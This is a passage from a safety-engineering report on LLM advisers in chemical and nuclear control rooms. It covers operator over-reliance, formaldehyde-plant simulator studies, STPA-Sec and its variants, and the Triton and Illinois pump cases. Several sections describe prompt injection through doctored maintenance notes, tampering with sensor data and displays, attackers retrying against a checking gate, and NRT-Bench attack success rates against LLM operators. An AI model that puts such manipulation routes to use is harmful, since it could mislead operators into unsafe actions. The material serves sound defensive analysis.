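On another day, the flow meter sticks at its normal reading just before the strainer clogs. The temperature is rising although the cooling valve is fully open, so the adviser correctly recommends opening the reserve cooling. But last month it gave the same recommendation during two start-ups that needed no extra cooling, and the operator has since made it a rule to trust the instrument when it disagrees with the adviser. That rule would have been right in the case of the old maintenance note, where the meter worked, but here it leads the operator to reject the advice and leave the reserve line shut. Comparing the flow reading with the valve position would have revealed the stuck meter, because a fully open valve should pass more water than a half-open one and the reading had not changed. The operator also has no record of how often the adviser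 has been right about a loss of cooling, and has only the memory of two false alarms to judge by.

Waiting for advice that never comes is harder to notice, because nothing happens. Suppose the connection to the language model drops just before the alarm. The console still displays "continue" from an hour ago. For months the adviser has updated its recommendation within a minute of any real trouble, so the operator assumes the unchanged screen means no action is needed. In one experiment described below, the suggestion panel had a button that blinked whenever the suggestion changed. This is a sensible way to draw attention to new advice, but if the connection were dead, the button wouldn't blink, just as it doesn't when the plant is healthy. The missing feedback is the time of the last update and a message that distinguishes "no action needed" from "no answer". With that feedback, the operator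 could start diagnosing the alarm alone while there was still time.

Operators lose this skill over years, and normal operation reveals little of the loss. The earlier estimate used invented rates of two cooling failures a year and wrong advice in one out of ten, which means the adviser is wrong about a cooling failure once every five years on average. Between those errors, an operator who checks the advice carefully and one who has forgotten how to check it will both agree with the adviser and get good results, so records of how often they follow the advice will look the same. Simulator drills with the adviser switched off would show who can still diagnose a loss of cooling, and drills with planted errors would show who can still catch bad advice.

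Thomas, in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, describes a pilot, Bryce McCormick, who had trained himself to fly with only the engines before he needed to. In 1972 the cargo door of his DC-10 blew out in flight, and part of the floor collapsed and cut the control cables. He landed the aircraft and nobody died. But he had trained on his own initiative, and a plant can't count on every operator to do that.

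### The formaldehyde plant experiments

Two papers from the same European research project tested AI support with people running a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Neither used a language model. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AI combined two other techniques. An influence diagram, a map of probabilities and consequences built from expert knowledge, identified the fault and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. A program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then calculated the exact setting for a control. The display showed this setting only if it fell within the range given by the diagram.

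The larger experiment is in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), *Managing the unexpected*. It had 92 participants in four groups of 23, and the analysis covered 87 of them. Group 1 had paper procedures and unfiltered alarms. Group 2 had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, group 3 also had its procedures on screen, and group 4 had all of this plus the AI. Each participant faced three faults:

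- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The tank's main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and regulate a pump in the meantime.
- The cooling water of a heat exchanger failed during an alarm flood. Only a worker in the field could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

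In the first two scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than group 3, which had the same screens without the AI. The AI group also triggered fewer alarms. After the nitrogen failure, it had less serious consequences, on a scale from a safe tank through air in the tank to a shutdown or an implosion. The result on consequences is the best one for the AI because it concerns what happened to the plant. The "overall performance" score also favoured the AI, but it is less informative because in these two scenarios it only ranks participants by recovery time.

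Speed may also matter less than it seems, since Amazu and colleagues found no reaction-time cut-off that helped predict whether a participant would fail. In the first scenario, nearly everybody succeeded with or without the AI, so there was little room for improvement.

The third scenario is the most like the constructed reactor, with its failed cooling and limited time. In this scenario, the AI group acknowledged more alarms than group 3, but no other difference was statistically significant. Comparing these two groups involved 34 tests across the three scenarios, of which one or two would look significant by chance, so the difference in acknowledgements may be due to chance. But groups of 21 people are too small to rule out a real benefit, because a test would reliably detect a difference in success rate only if it were roughly 30 to 40 percentage points or more.

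The researchers also estimated each group's probability of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

| Group | Nitrogen failure, network | Nitrogen failure, regression | Cooling failure, network | Cooling failure, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paper, all alarms | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 2: paper, filtered alarms | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
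| 3: on-screen procedures, filtered alarms | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 4: the same as group 3, plus AI | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

For the cooling failure, the AI group ranks third in the network and first in the regression. The regression uses a single coefficient for group number, which favours a steady rise or fall from group 1 to group 4, so it could hardly have ranked group 2 best. The network's ranking is therefore somewhat more believable, but its gap between groups 3 and 4 amounts to about one person out of 21. Under the alarm flood, the clearest improvement came from filtering the alarms, which reduced errors significantly between groups 1 and 2.

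Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without the AI, using simulator logs, eye trackers, smartwatches and questionnaires. They report 47 participants, but their groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Both papers use the same published dataset and probably share many participants, so the second set of results doesn't independently confirm the first.

The AI group again reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but it scored lower on both measures of situational awareness, which is how well a person knows what is going on in the plant. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased, which contradicts their results section. The results section is more reliable because it reports the group comparison directly. Overall, the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. But the researchers averaged each person's results over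 the three scenarios, so a benefit in an easy scenario could have cancelled out harm in a hard one.

Lower workload would probably reduce errors, while lower awareness would probably increase them. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire scores to their regression, higher workload was associated with more errors and higher awareness with fewer. Participants filled in the questionnaires between scenarios, so someone whose reactor had just overheated may have reported lower awareness because of it. Even so, a plant that measured only workload would detect the adviser's benefit but miss any loss of awareness, which may increase errors.

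The eye-tracking results suggest a possible reason for the lower awareness. People with the AI looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures, and they opened fewer of the screens showing separate sections of the plant. Their habits varied a lot. One participant followed only the AI's steps, another used only the written procedures, and a third compared the two. Participants who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions tended to open more screens and look longer at each point, so checking appears to take time.

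The participants weren't experienced operators. Abbas and colleagues describe their participants as non-expert students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Amazu and colleagues recruited master's students in chemical engineering and some staff, with an average age of 25, but don't report the proportion of each. An experienced operator might need the AI less and spot a bad suggestion more quickly. Long experience with a reliable adviser could also make an operator less inclined to look for bad suggestions, and sessions of 15 to 18 minutes are too short to show this effect.

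Logs like these could also give a supervisor feedback on the operator. The Bayesian network correctly identified 78% of the failures from participants' behaviour, with the number of alarms as the strongest sign. But the alarms were counted over the whole scenario, so the result doesn't show that the network could have warned anyone in time. Abbas and colleagues used a different model on logs that build up during the scenario and reported 95.8% accuracy in predicting failure under the alarm flood. They have yet to test whether acting on such a warning would help.

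### Less work or less checking

Advice plausibly reduces both workload and error. Besides their own results, Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, and participants reported less mental effort. If an adviser saves an operator from searching manuals during an alarm flood, the operator could use the time to look at the plant.

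The formaldehyde experiments don't show that people used the time this way, and they can't measure over-reliance. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested setting as optimal, so they counted any departure from it as the participant's error. They found that people who stayed close to it recovered faster, as one would expect if the advice was good. The results don't show what those people would have done with bad advice. The evidence from Port Arthur, where Klein counted operators' action on the steam alerts as validation, has the same problem. It shows that operators relied on the alerts, but judging whether they relied on them too much would require knowing what they did when an alert was wrong.

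It is also unclear how far these results apply to an adviser built on a language model. Its explanations and answers to questions may help an operator find a mistaken assumption, or may make that assumption more convincing. It can also give different advice for the same alarm, which could lead operators to distrust it even when it is right.

For the constructed reactor, the two kinds of error can go into one calculation. It needs *r*, the earlier *p* (the probability of wrong advice when the cooling has failed) and *q*, the probability that the operator rejects right advice. If rejecting right advice always leads to the wrong action and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one, the probability that the operator mishandles a cooling failure is

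*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

With *p* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and an invented *q* of 0.02, this gives 0.05 + 0.018 = 0.068. If operators without an adviser mishandle 10% of cooling failures, the adviser helps. Suppose management then warns operators that AI makes mistakes, and their increased scepticism lowers *r* to 0.3 but raises *q* to 0.08. The result is 0.03 + 0.072 = 0.102, slightly worse than having no adviser. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice in this example, so a small increase in *q* can cancel a large decrease in *r*. A general warning is therefore a weak remedy. Feedback such as the jacket flow is more promising because it helps operators tell wrong advice from right, which can reduce *r* without increasing *q*.

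The plant could estimate *r* and *q* by running cooling failures on a simulator with its own operators and planting some wrong recommendations among the right ones. It would also need a comparison group without the adviser. The estimates would be rough. If 20 operators each receive one wrong recommendation and 10 follow it, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 27% to 73%. Giving each operator many wrong recommendations would add data but probably make the estimate of *r* too low, because operators who have fallen for one will be looking for the next.

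## Adding deliberate manipulation with STPA-Sec and its variants

In every scenario so far, the bad advice was accidental. An attacker might instead want the reactor's adviser to recommend continuing when the cooling fails. The attacker could be an outsider, a contractor or a supplier's employee, and could change either the adviser or something it reads.

An attacker can cause errors to occur together that would rarely coincide by accident. Suppose the operator will miss a cooling failure only if the adviser wrongly recommends "continue" and the flow meter also shows a normal flow. If each error happens by accident in 1 of 100 cooling failures, independently of the other, both happen in 1 of 10,000. At two cooling failures a year, that is once in 5,000 years, and many teams would drop the scenario. But somebody who can change the flow reading that the console and the adviser share can produce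 both errors at once. STPA-Sec extends STPA to include deliberate attack among the causes of unsafe control, which brings such scenarios back into the analysis.

### What STPA-Sec keeps and what it adds

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) observe that safety and security specialists share the task of preventing losses. They ask what in the system's structure let it enter a vulnerable state that a threat could exploit, whereas security analysis tends to treat the threat as the cause of the loss. On this view, it matters less whether anybody meant to cause the loss.

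The first three steps hardly change. The constructed reactor's analysts keep their losses and add any that an adversary might want to cause, such as the theft of confidential process data. Some descriptions of STPA-Sec replace "hazard" with "vulnerability", but H-1, the reactor exceeding 110 °C, fits either term. The control structure and the table of unsafe advice also stay the same. In the fourth step, the analysts add deliberate actions to the causal scenarios. For row 3, where the adviser recommends "continue" while the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising, they ask who could cause this deliberately and through which part of the diagram.

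Young and Leveson want security, operations and domain experts to do this work together. At the reactor, a security specialist would know who can edit the adviser's document store, and an operator would know that a normal start-up looks much like a loss of cooling. Neither of them alone would find that a misplaced start-up procedure could be used for manipulation.

Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, argue that STPA-Sec's control-loop diagrams lead analysts to overlook the channels that carry commands, as well as any data outside the loops. In their example of a water cooling system, an analyst using STPA-Sec would ask when "increase the water flow" is dangerous, but not who could interfere with the link that carries the command. The analyst could also miss breaches of confidentiality, where somebody reads data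 without changing anything. Yu et al. add that STPA-Sec offers little guidance on finding deliberate scenarios, because its guide words come from safety analysis.

The complaint about guidance seems the stronger of the two. When Yu et al. applied STPA-Sec to a digital car key, they did find a leaked password as an insecure control action and eavesdropping on the channel as one of its causes. However, they had already listed leaks of sensitive information in the first step. A team that starts with a complete list of losses may therefore find these problems using STPA-Sec too.

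For the reactor, that means adding L-5: outsiders obtain confidential information about the plant. An adviser makes this loss more likely because each prompt collects readings, procedures and notes in one place, and the prompt may then go to a vendor's servers. The two gas plants where GE Vernova installed its assistant keep their data on site, so their prompts don't go to outside servers.

### Three variants and one doctored note

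Friedberg and colleagues (2017) combined safety and security analysis in STPA-SafeSec. As Yu et al. describe it, the method adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure to real components. On the reactor's diagram, the arrow from the maintenance notes to the adviser would become a particular server, database account and network link, which a security engineer can inspect. However, the team needs an inventory of hardware and networks, which may not exist early in a design and needs updating whenever the plant changes. If the vendor hosts the language model, the team can't complete the map without the vendor's help.

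STPA-DFSec, the method that Yu et al. propose, replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. The boxes are functions that process data, such as "encrypt" or "transmit", and the arrows are the data that pass between them. The analysts look for three ways in which each function could be insecure:

- it does not run, although it may appear to have run
- it runs, but with altered inputs or under conditions that make the result insecure
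- it runs too slowly

They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, its computing resources and its links.

For the car key, the two methods divided the same problems differently. One STPA-Sec scenario, a malicious change to the phone's software, corresponded to three STPA-DFSec scenarios: a bypassed function, a forged key and a modified algorithm. Conversely, a weakness in one function could affect several control actions, because registering, logging in and locking the doors all use the same encryption and transmission. Yu et al. recommend STPA-DFSec to designers of the technical structure and STPA-Sec to people who decide what the system should do. They acknowledge that STPA-DFSec does not rank the scenarios it finds. The car key was a toy example, and because they assumed it worked properly unless attacked, their comparison doesn't test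 whether the method can handle accidents and attacks together.

The third variant is SAFE (Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors). *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) combines an adversary model from security research with a classification of faults from safety research. Analysts first record the immediate effect of an error on a component, then consider the cause of the error separately. For example, a flow reading that is too high has the same immediate effect on the component that receives it whether the meter has drifted or somebody has altered the number.

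*A Development and Assurance Process for Medical Application Platform Apps* (Procter, 2016) presents SAFE, a hazard analysis for medical devices that work together. Its main example is a system that stops a painkiller pump when the patient shows signs of breathing trouble. The three parts of SAFE cover the fundamentals of the system, the dangers that reach a component from outside, and the faults that arise inside it, which Procter sorts into 18 classes. He describes SAFE as more rigorous and easier than STPA, but his thesis gives only hypothesised results for the user study that would test this. He also says that SAFE does not replace STPA and is meant for the hardware and software parts of a system, so analysts would still need to cover the reactor's operator separately.

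The doctored maintenance note shows what each method adds and what it costs:

| Method | What the analysts would record | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | The adviser recommends "continue" because somebody changed a note that it reads | the control structure |
| STPA-SafeSec | The same, with the server that holds the notes and the networks that can reach it | an inventory of hardware and networks |
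| STPA-DFSec | The function "search the notes" runs correctly on an altered input | a map of the data flows |
| SAFE | The adviser receives a believable but false statement, with the cause in a separate entry | a model of each component and its inputs |

Of the three variants, STPA-DFSec best fits an adviser whose main weakness is the text and data it reads, because it follows each item from its source to the prompt. It is not enough by itself because, as Yu et al. write, it does not consider what the data mean to the application. A doctored note that is dangerous only because of what it claims about the reactor can come from an authorised account, in the right format and over an encrypted link, and pass every check on the data.

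The constructed analysis therefore uses STPA-Sec for the losses, the control structure and the table of unsafe advice, then STPA-DFSec for the path into and out of the language model. It also uses SAFE's rule of writing down effects before causes. The STPA-SafeSec mapping can wait until the plant's hardware has been chosen.

### Row 3 with an adversary

Seven functions lie on the path from the plant to the operator. The software copies the sensor readings, searches the procedures, searches the notes and assembles the prompt. The model generates a recommendation, the gate checks it and the console displays it. Each function can be insecure in three ways, so the team has 7 × 3 = 21 entries to consider. Each entry can have five kinds of cause, which gives at most 105 combinations. Many will be empty, as they were for the car key.

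For "search the notes", the three entries are:

- The search does not run, but the prompt looks complete. The adviser takes the absence of notes to mean that the instruments have no known problems.
- The search runs on notes that somebody has altered.
- The search takes so long that the adviser misses its three-minute deadline. This leads to row 1, where the adviser should recommend the reserve cooling in time, and not to row 3.

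The second entry is still too broad. Somebody could alter a note in countless ways, and most of them would not affect the reactor. Writing down effects before causes narrows it, because only a few effects could make "continue" seem right when cooling has been lost. The cooling could appear to work, the rising temperature could appear normal, or the reading that shows the failure could appear untrustworthy. The analysts can check every input for these three effects without predicting the wording that would produce them.

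Prompt injection adds a fourth effect, because injected text can change what the adviser does even when its process model of the reactor is correct. In an ordinary control loop, a false reading can mislead a controller but can't rewrite its control algorithm. Text in a prompt can in effect do both, so the horizontal arrow from the maintainers to the adviser no longer shows everything a note can do. For the security analysis, the team should add a downward arrow to the adviser from everyone who can write text that it reads. Maintainers, procedure writers and the companies that send in equipment manuals all become possible controllers of the adviser.

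In general terms, these are the points where an adversary could act, with the evidence that could still reveal the cooling failure:

| Point | How it could lead the operator to continue | What could still reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | the cooling flow looks normal | the temperature trend and the position of the cooling valve |
| Retrieved documents | a procedure appears to allow waiting | the flow reading on the operator's console |
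| Maintenance notes | a note discredits the flow meter or contains an instruction to the model | the flow reading, if the operator still trusts it |
| Model supply chain, including updates and standing instructions | the adviser gives bad advice on correct inputs | all the plant's instruments |
| Operator's display | the console shows "continue" although the adviser recommended the reserve cooling | the adviser's log and any separate instrument panel |

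The effect of tampering with sensor data depends on where it happens. If an attacker alters only the adviser's copy of the readings, the console still displays the true flow. If the attacker alters the readings before they are split between the console and the adviser, the operator and the adviser both receive false readings, as does any gate that uses the same data.

Manipulation of the display belongs with the fourth-step causal scenarios in which a safe control action fails to take effect. It is not strictly a cause of row 3, because the adviser gave the right advice. A team that looked only for reasons why the adviser might be wrong would miss the manipulation.

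The list also omits when somebody makes the change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the layer of the system they act on and by how long they take to show an effect. The fastest take effect within one response. Others persist through a session, build up across sessions or lie in the model's weights or training data. A doctored note in the reactor's document store could have no effect for months, until an alarm prompts a search that returns it. Tests on the day the adviser goes into service would miss the note if somebody added it later or if no test question retrieved it.

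None of the benchmarks that Chu surveyed tested the two slowest classes. One person sorted all 116 papers, so the exact counts are open to dispute, but the finding of no tests at all depends less on how he classified individual papers. Chu also claims to prove that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Taken literally, this seems too strong for a plant, because a gate that checks "continue" against the live cooling flow could catch row 3 whether the cause was a doctored note or a tampered model, provided the flow reading was true.

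### Automating the search for scenarios

Finding scenarios of deliberate manipulation requires knowledge that process engineers often lack, such as which known security flaws affect a particular wireless protocol. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) present a tool of the same name that tries to supply this knowledge for medical devices. They describe it as the first automated tool to assist STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning.

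Their motivating example resembles the reactor's adviser. A glucose meter sends readings to a phone, the phone sends them to a machine-learning model in the cloud, and the model recommends an insulin dose. The patient then injects the dose, or a pump delivers it automatically. Someone who alters a reading anywhere along this path could cause a wrong dose without tampering with the model.

SAMD starts with the control structure and the device's documents, and works in three stages:

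1. It extracts the technologies that each connected device uses, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system. It discards any term that doesn't appear word for word in the documents, which limits hallucination.
2. It looks up each technology in a public database of security flaws and takes the ten most recent entries. A language model then judges whether each flaw could let somebody insert or change the data that the medical model receives.
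3. A language model writes out scenarios that connect the remaining flaws to a wrong prediction.

Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, using GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. All the technologies it extracted in the first stage were correct. Its precision for flaws averaged 63.2%, so more than a third of those it retrieved did not belong. They reported 95.3% accuracy for the scenarios, the longest of which took 191.64 seconds.

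These figures support using SAMD to draft a list for an expert, but not the paper's description of the output as all possible ways to inject false data. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that were correct, so it doesn't measure how many the tool missed. Another language model judged the scenarios, and it may overlook some of the same things as the model that wrote them. The tool is also limited to known flaws, so it can't anticipate unknown ones.

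Hallajiyan and colleagues say that in industrial control, a single manufacturer typically designs and integrates both the device and its cloud software. Medical models instead take data from devices made by many companies, and patients or hospitals often connect the devices. The constructed plant looks more like the medical case, because its sensors, control system, maintenance records and language model could come from four companies, and the plant would have to connect them. SAMD's general procedure should therefore carry over. The analyst lists everything that feeds the model, finds the known flaws in each item, and traces whether they could alter an input that matters.

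Several details of SAMD would need to change. Plants often keep control equipment for decades, so a search that stops at the ten most recent flaws could miss those that affect an old controller. SAMD also covers only false data that reach a model in use, not tampering during training or updates. It filters out flaws that only disclose information, so it would not help with L-5.

The doctored note is an even bigger gap because a maintainer who writes a false note with a valid account exploits no product flaw, so the database would have no entry for it. A plant could add such cases by listing who has permission to write to each source as well as which flaws affect it.

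### Attacking the system instead of the model

In red teaming, a group acts as the adversary and looks for ways to attack a system. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) repeats two criticisms of red teaming for generative AI that Sinha, their colleague at the Software Engineering Institute, made in 2025: it concentrates on the model and neglects the rest of the system, and it often doesn't connect its findings to real-world harm.

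Both criticisms would apply to a red team that spent a week getting the reactor's adviser to reveal its standing instructions. That might be a weakness, but the team would still have to show how it leads to H-1. Another team might find, without ever touching the model, that a contractor can edit the maintenance notes. A report on the model alone would omit this finding, even though the contractor's access is much closer to causing a runaway.

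Walsh and colleagues tried to correct this by having both sides of a wargame use STPA-Sec. In their constructed scenario, a swarm of drones watches a military base, and a language-model agent is placed between the drones and one human operator. The defenders (the blue team) identified losses, hazards and unsafe control actions in the usual way, then tried to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The attackers (the red team) chose which losses to cause. They did not fully know the design, so they based a conceptual control structure on what any such system would have to do.

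The red team guessed five responsibilities, such as avoiding obstacles and recognising reportable events, and all five existed in the real design. Keeping the design secret would therefore have given limited protection. An outsider could reason about the constructed reactor in the same way, because any cooled reactor needs somebody or something to judge whether the cooling works.

Both teams listed the same four losses but in a different order. The blue team (the defenders) started with death and injury, while the red team (the attackers) started with the loss of sensitive information. The blue team also missed a hazard that the red team found, a drone becoming uncontrollable. The reactor's team could miss a hazard too, and this would affect the rest of the analysis because every later step in STPA follows from the first list of hazards.

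The red team proposed 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to the system, the blue team had not anticipated 11, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Many of the 21 did not target the AI model. One successful attack exploited the drones' rule of investigating ambiguous signs, which could draw them away from the real threat. The drones would have been working as designed, much as the reactor's search is when it returns a start-up procedure.

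Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. In the exercise, 10 of the 21 attacks were anticipated, which shows that the method can help. Without a comparison team, though, the exercise can't show that another method would have done worse. The success rate also doesn't predict how a real attack would go. The outcomes seem to rest at least partly on judgement, as the teams left one attack undecided until somebody could test it in practice.

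A plant could run this exercise before buying an adviser, because it needs only people, a control structure and some time. The blue team would include an operator and the person who maintains the document store. The red team would get the vendor's public brochures. The plant would add each attack the blue team failed to anticipate to the analysis as a new causal scenario, and test any disputed attacks in the simulator.

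### LLM operators under attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published experiment to a control room. It simulates a nuclear plant in text and uses a language model to play all five members of the operating team, including a safety adviser. The team had to protect six critical safety functions while an attacker sent up to ten messages in a session. The attacker, also a language model, could pose as an outsider, an insider, a supplier or an auxiliary AI agent. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost a safety function. Eliciting an offensive or forbidden sentence was not enough, which avoids the problem described in the wargame paper.

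In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% with GPT-5.4 mini, 11.4% with Qwen3.5 35B and 12.1% with Gemma 4 26B. In a separate experiment, the attacker generated new messages for each of two models, with about 574 sessions per model. The rates were much higher:

| Model | Replayed messages | New messages for each model |
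|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |

The order of the two models also reversed. A live attacker can adapt to what the model does, unlike a replayed message, which may explain much of the difference. The replayed sessions were also a curated selection, so a direct comparison is uncertain. Still, the 8.7 to 12.1% range should not reassure plant operators who expect a persistent adversary.

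No replayed session defeated all four models, while 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. This is roughly what one would expect if the models failed independently at their individual rates, which would give about 55 sessions that defeat at least one model and almost none (0.02) that defeat all four. Lee and colleagues, however, take the result as a sign that the models have largely different weaknesses. Independent failures would still be good news for a plant that wanted several models to check each other, although Lee and colleagues caution that an adaptive attacker could look for the weakest model on the panel.

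Turning on all ten guardrails, which are rules that block or modify messages and actions, reduced the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest the reason may be that the guardrails respond to structured output, such as action requests and citations, while Claude more often wrote ordinary prose. This is a concern for any adviser that answers in free text.

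The simulated safety adviser is especially relevant to the reactor because, in the mode tested, it could advise the team but could not veto anything. The rates of successful attack with and without it were:

| Plant condition and guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini, no adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, no adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, none | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
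| Steady, all ten | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Accident, none | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Accident, all ten | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the adviser helped one model and seemed to hurt the other. In their logs, the adviser running on Claude approved many requests from impostors that the one running on GPT-5.4 mini rejected. But each figure comes from about 72 sessions, so differences of up to roughly 15 percentage points could be chance. Only two of the eight comparisons exceed that, and both concern GPT-5.4 mini. The adviser greatly reduced successful attacks in steady operation with guardrails, but they increased when the plant was already in an accident and had no guardrails. With eight comparisons, that increase could also be chance. Averaged over the four conditions, the adviser lowered the attack success rate by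 about three points for each model, which is too little to rule out chance.

An adviser therefore doesn't reliably protect a team from manipulation, and these results are too noisy to show when it makes the team more vulnerable. The adviser also ran on the same model as the operators it advised, so they probably shared many weaknesses. A human operator at the constructed reactor would have different weaknesses from the adviser's.

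The simulator does not model reactor physics in detail, the four models are fairly small, and each ran with a single random seed. No people took part in the test, and a fixed set of rules answered when an LLM operator asked for approval of a high-impact action. The experiment therefore can't show how often a human operator would rely on manipulated advice (the *r* of the earlier estimates). That probability could be higher here than for accidental errors, because an adversary can choose advice that the operator is likely to believe.

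## Telling an accidental fault from manipulation

The analysts in the constructed reactor example have now listed possible accidents and attacks side by side. But an engineer who finds a bad recommendation in the log the next morning can't tell from this list which kind of cause produced it. Causal scenarios only describe possibilities, and choosing between them takes evidence from the plant.

### How far prevention can ignore intent

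Young and Leveson argue that safety and security differ mainly in intent. Safety specialists try to prevent losses that well-meaning people cause unintentionally, while security specialists try to prevent losses that malicious people cause on purpose. Nobody may ever learn what a person intended, but this may not matter if most of the effort goes into preventing the loss. Designers control the system's design but usually know little about who might attack it.

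One of Young and Leveson's examples is friendly fire, in which a crew shoots at a friendly aircraft because it believes the aircraft is an enemy. The crew may have lost some data by accident, or an enemy may have fed it false data, but the wrong belief and the unsafe action are the same in both cases. They still want analysts to consider intent, but only once they know which functions have to keep working, so that a plant doesn't build its defences against the wrong attacker.

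This is convincing for the reactor as long as the question is what to build. Designers can build a gate that checks "continue" against the live cooling flow without guessing who might tamper with a note, and the gate would also stop some people they had never thought of.

The argument is weaker once the gate is in use, because an adversary can react to it. Suppose the gate misses 2% of doctored notes, independently of one another, and an attacker can try 50 different ones. The chance that at least one gets through is

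1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Unlike a model fault, an attacker can keep trying to get past the gate. If the attacker learns that the gate depends on the flow reading, they may also alter that reading, which both defeats the gate and misleads the operator.

The right repair also depends on the cause. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, give the example of a water-level sensor that sends wrong measurements. Replacing the sensor makes sense if it has failed, but an attacker who tampered with it can tamper with the new one too. Similarly, deleting a doctored note leaves its author's account open, so that person can doctor another. The opposite mistake is to treat a retrieval fault as an attack and lock every maintainer out of the document store, which doesn't fix the fault.

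### Two wrong diagnoses

In June 2017 a controller in the safety instrumented system at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the plant, although everything seemed to be working normally. The controller was a Triconex unit made by Schneider Electric. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists tested it at the plant and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and the refinery restarted after seven days. The *Case Study* dates the shutdown to Friday 2 June, while press accounts place it on a Saturday.

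Intruders had been in the company's network since at least May, and their malware, later called Triton, had caused the trip. The wrong diagnosis gave them two more months of access. On 4 August six controllers tripped and the refinery stopped again, this time for ten days, and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said the June inquiry had included a mechanical and engineering analysis but not a cybersecurity one (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). Investigators who look only for mechanical causes can't learn much about possible manipulation, even if they are thorough.

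The August investigators searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. They then found the attack tools, which the intruders had carelessly left on an engineering workstation. At first nobody could rule out an insider. The investigators also found malware that was unrelated to Triton and had been there for years, so the presence of malware alone would not have proved that it caused the shutdown.

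The case has elements of both accident and attack. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the malware caused a fault, which led the safety systems to start both emergency shutdowns. E&E News's sources also thought that the attackers had not meant to set off the August shutdown, although Idaho National Laboratory describes only the June one as accidental. By the Justice Department's account, the engineers in June were right that there was a fault, but it was in software that an attacker had installed. An adviser could fail in the same way if someone planted text to steal data and the text also happened to disrupt the search for procedures.

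The refinery's security team responded by changing passwords and introducing login codes sent by text message. But the attackers could already edit the company's contact lists, so they changed the phone numbers for certain accounts and received the codes themselves.

Investigators in Illinois made the opposite mistake in 2011. In November a consultant investigating a failed pump at the Curran-Gardner water district noticed that somebody had logged in to the control system from a Russian internet address in June. The district reported this to the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, according to CIO's *FAQ*. On 10 November a state intelligence centre alleged that an intruder had made the control system switch on and off until the pump burned out.

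The login was genuine, but it belonged to the district's contractor, Jim Mimlitz. He was on a family holiday in Russia when the district asked him to examine some historical data. He told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly if investigators had phoned him.

ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, heard of the allegation on 16 November. Its staff went to the site, interviewed people, inspected the equipment and collected logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published a week later, found no evidence of an intrusion. ICS-CERT (2011) later added that an independent inspector had traced the failure to physical and mechanical problems that had developed over time.

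Anyone who searches months of logs after a failure is likely to find something strange. If an innocent but odd entry appears on 1% of days, the chance of finding at least one in five months of logs (about 150 days) is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%. The Russian login looked like strong evidence partly because nobody had asked how many other odd entries would have seemed just as suspicious.

The Illinois pump failure never affected the district's customers, whereas the security firm Dragos believed that the attack on Petro Rabigh's controllers could have killed people. These two cases can't show whether faults are mistaken for attacks more often than the reverse, because both were chosen for having been misdiagnosed.

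### The floodgate network

Chockalingam and colleagues built a tool to help operators tell an accidental fault from manipulation. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables represent probabilistic influence. It covers one problem, wrong measurements from a water-level sensor at a Dutch floodgate. These could close the gate and delay ships, or open it and cause a flood.

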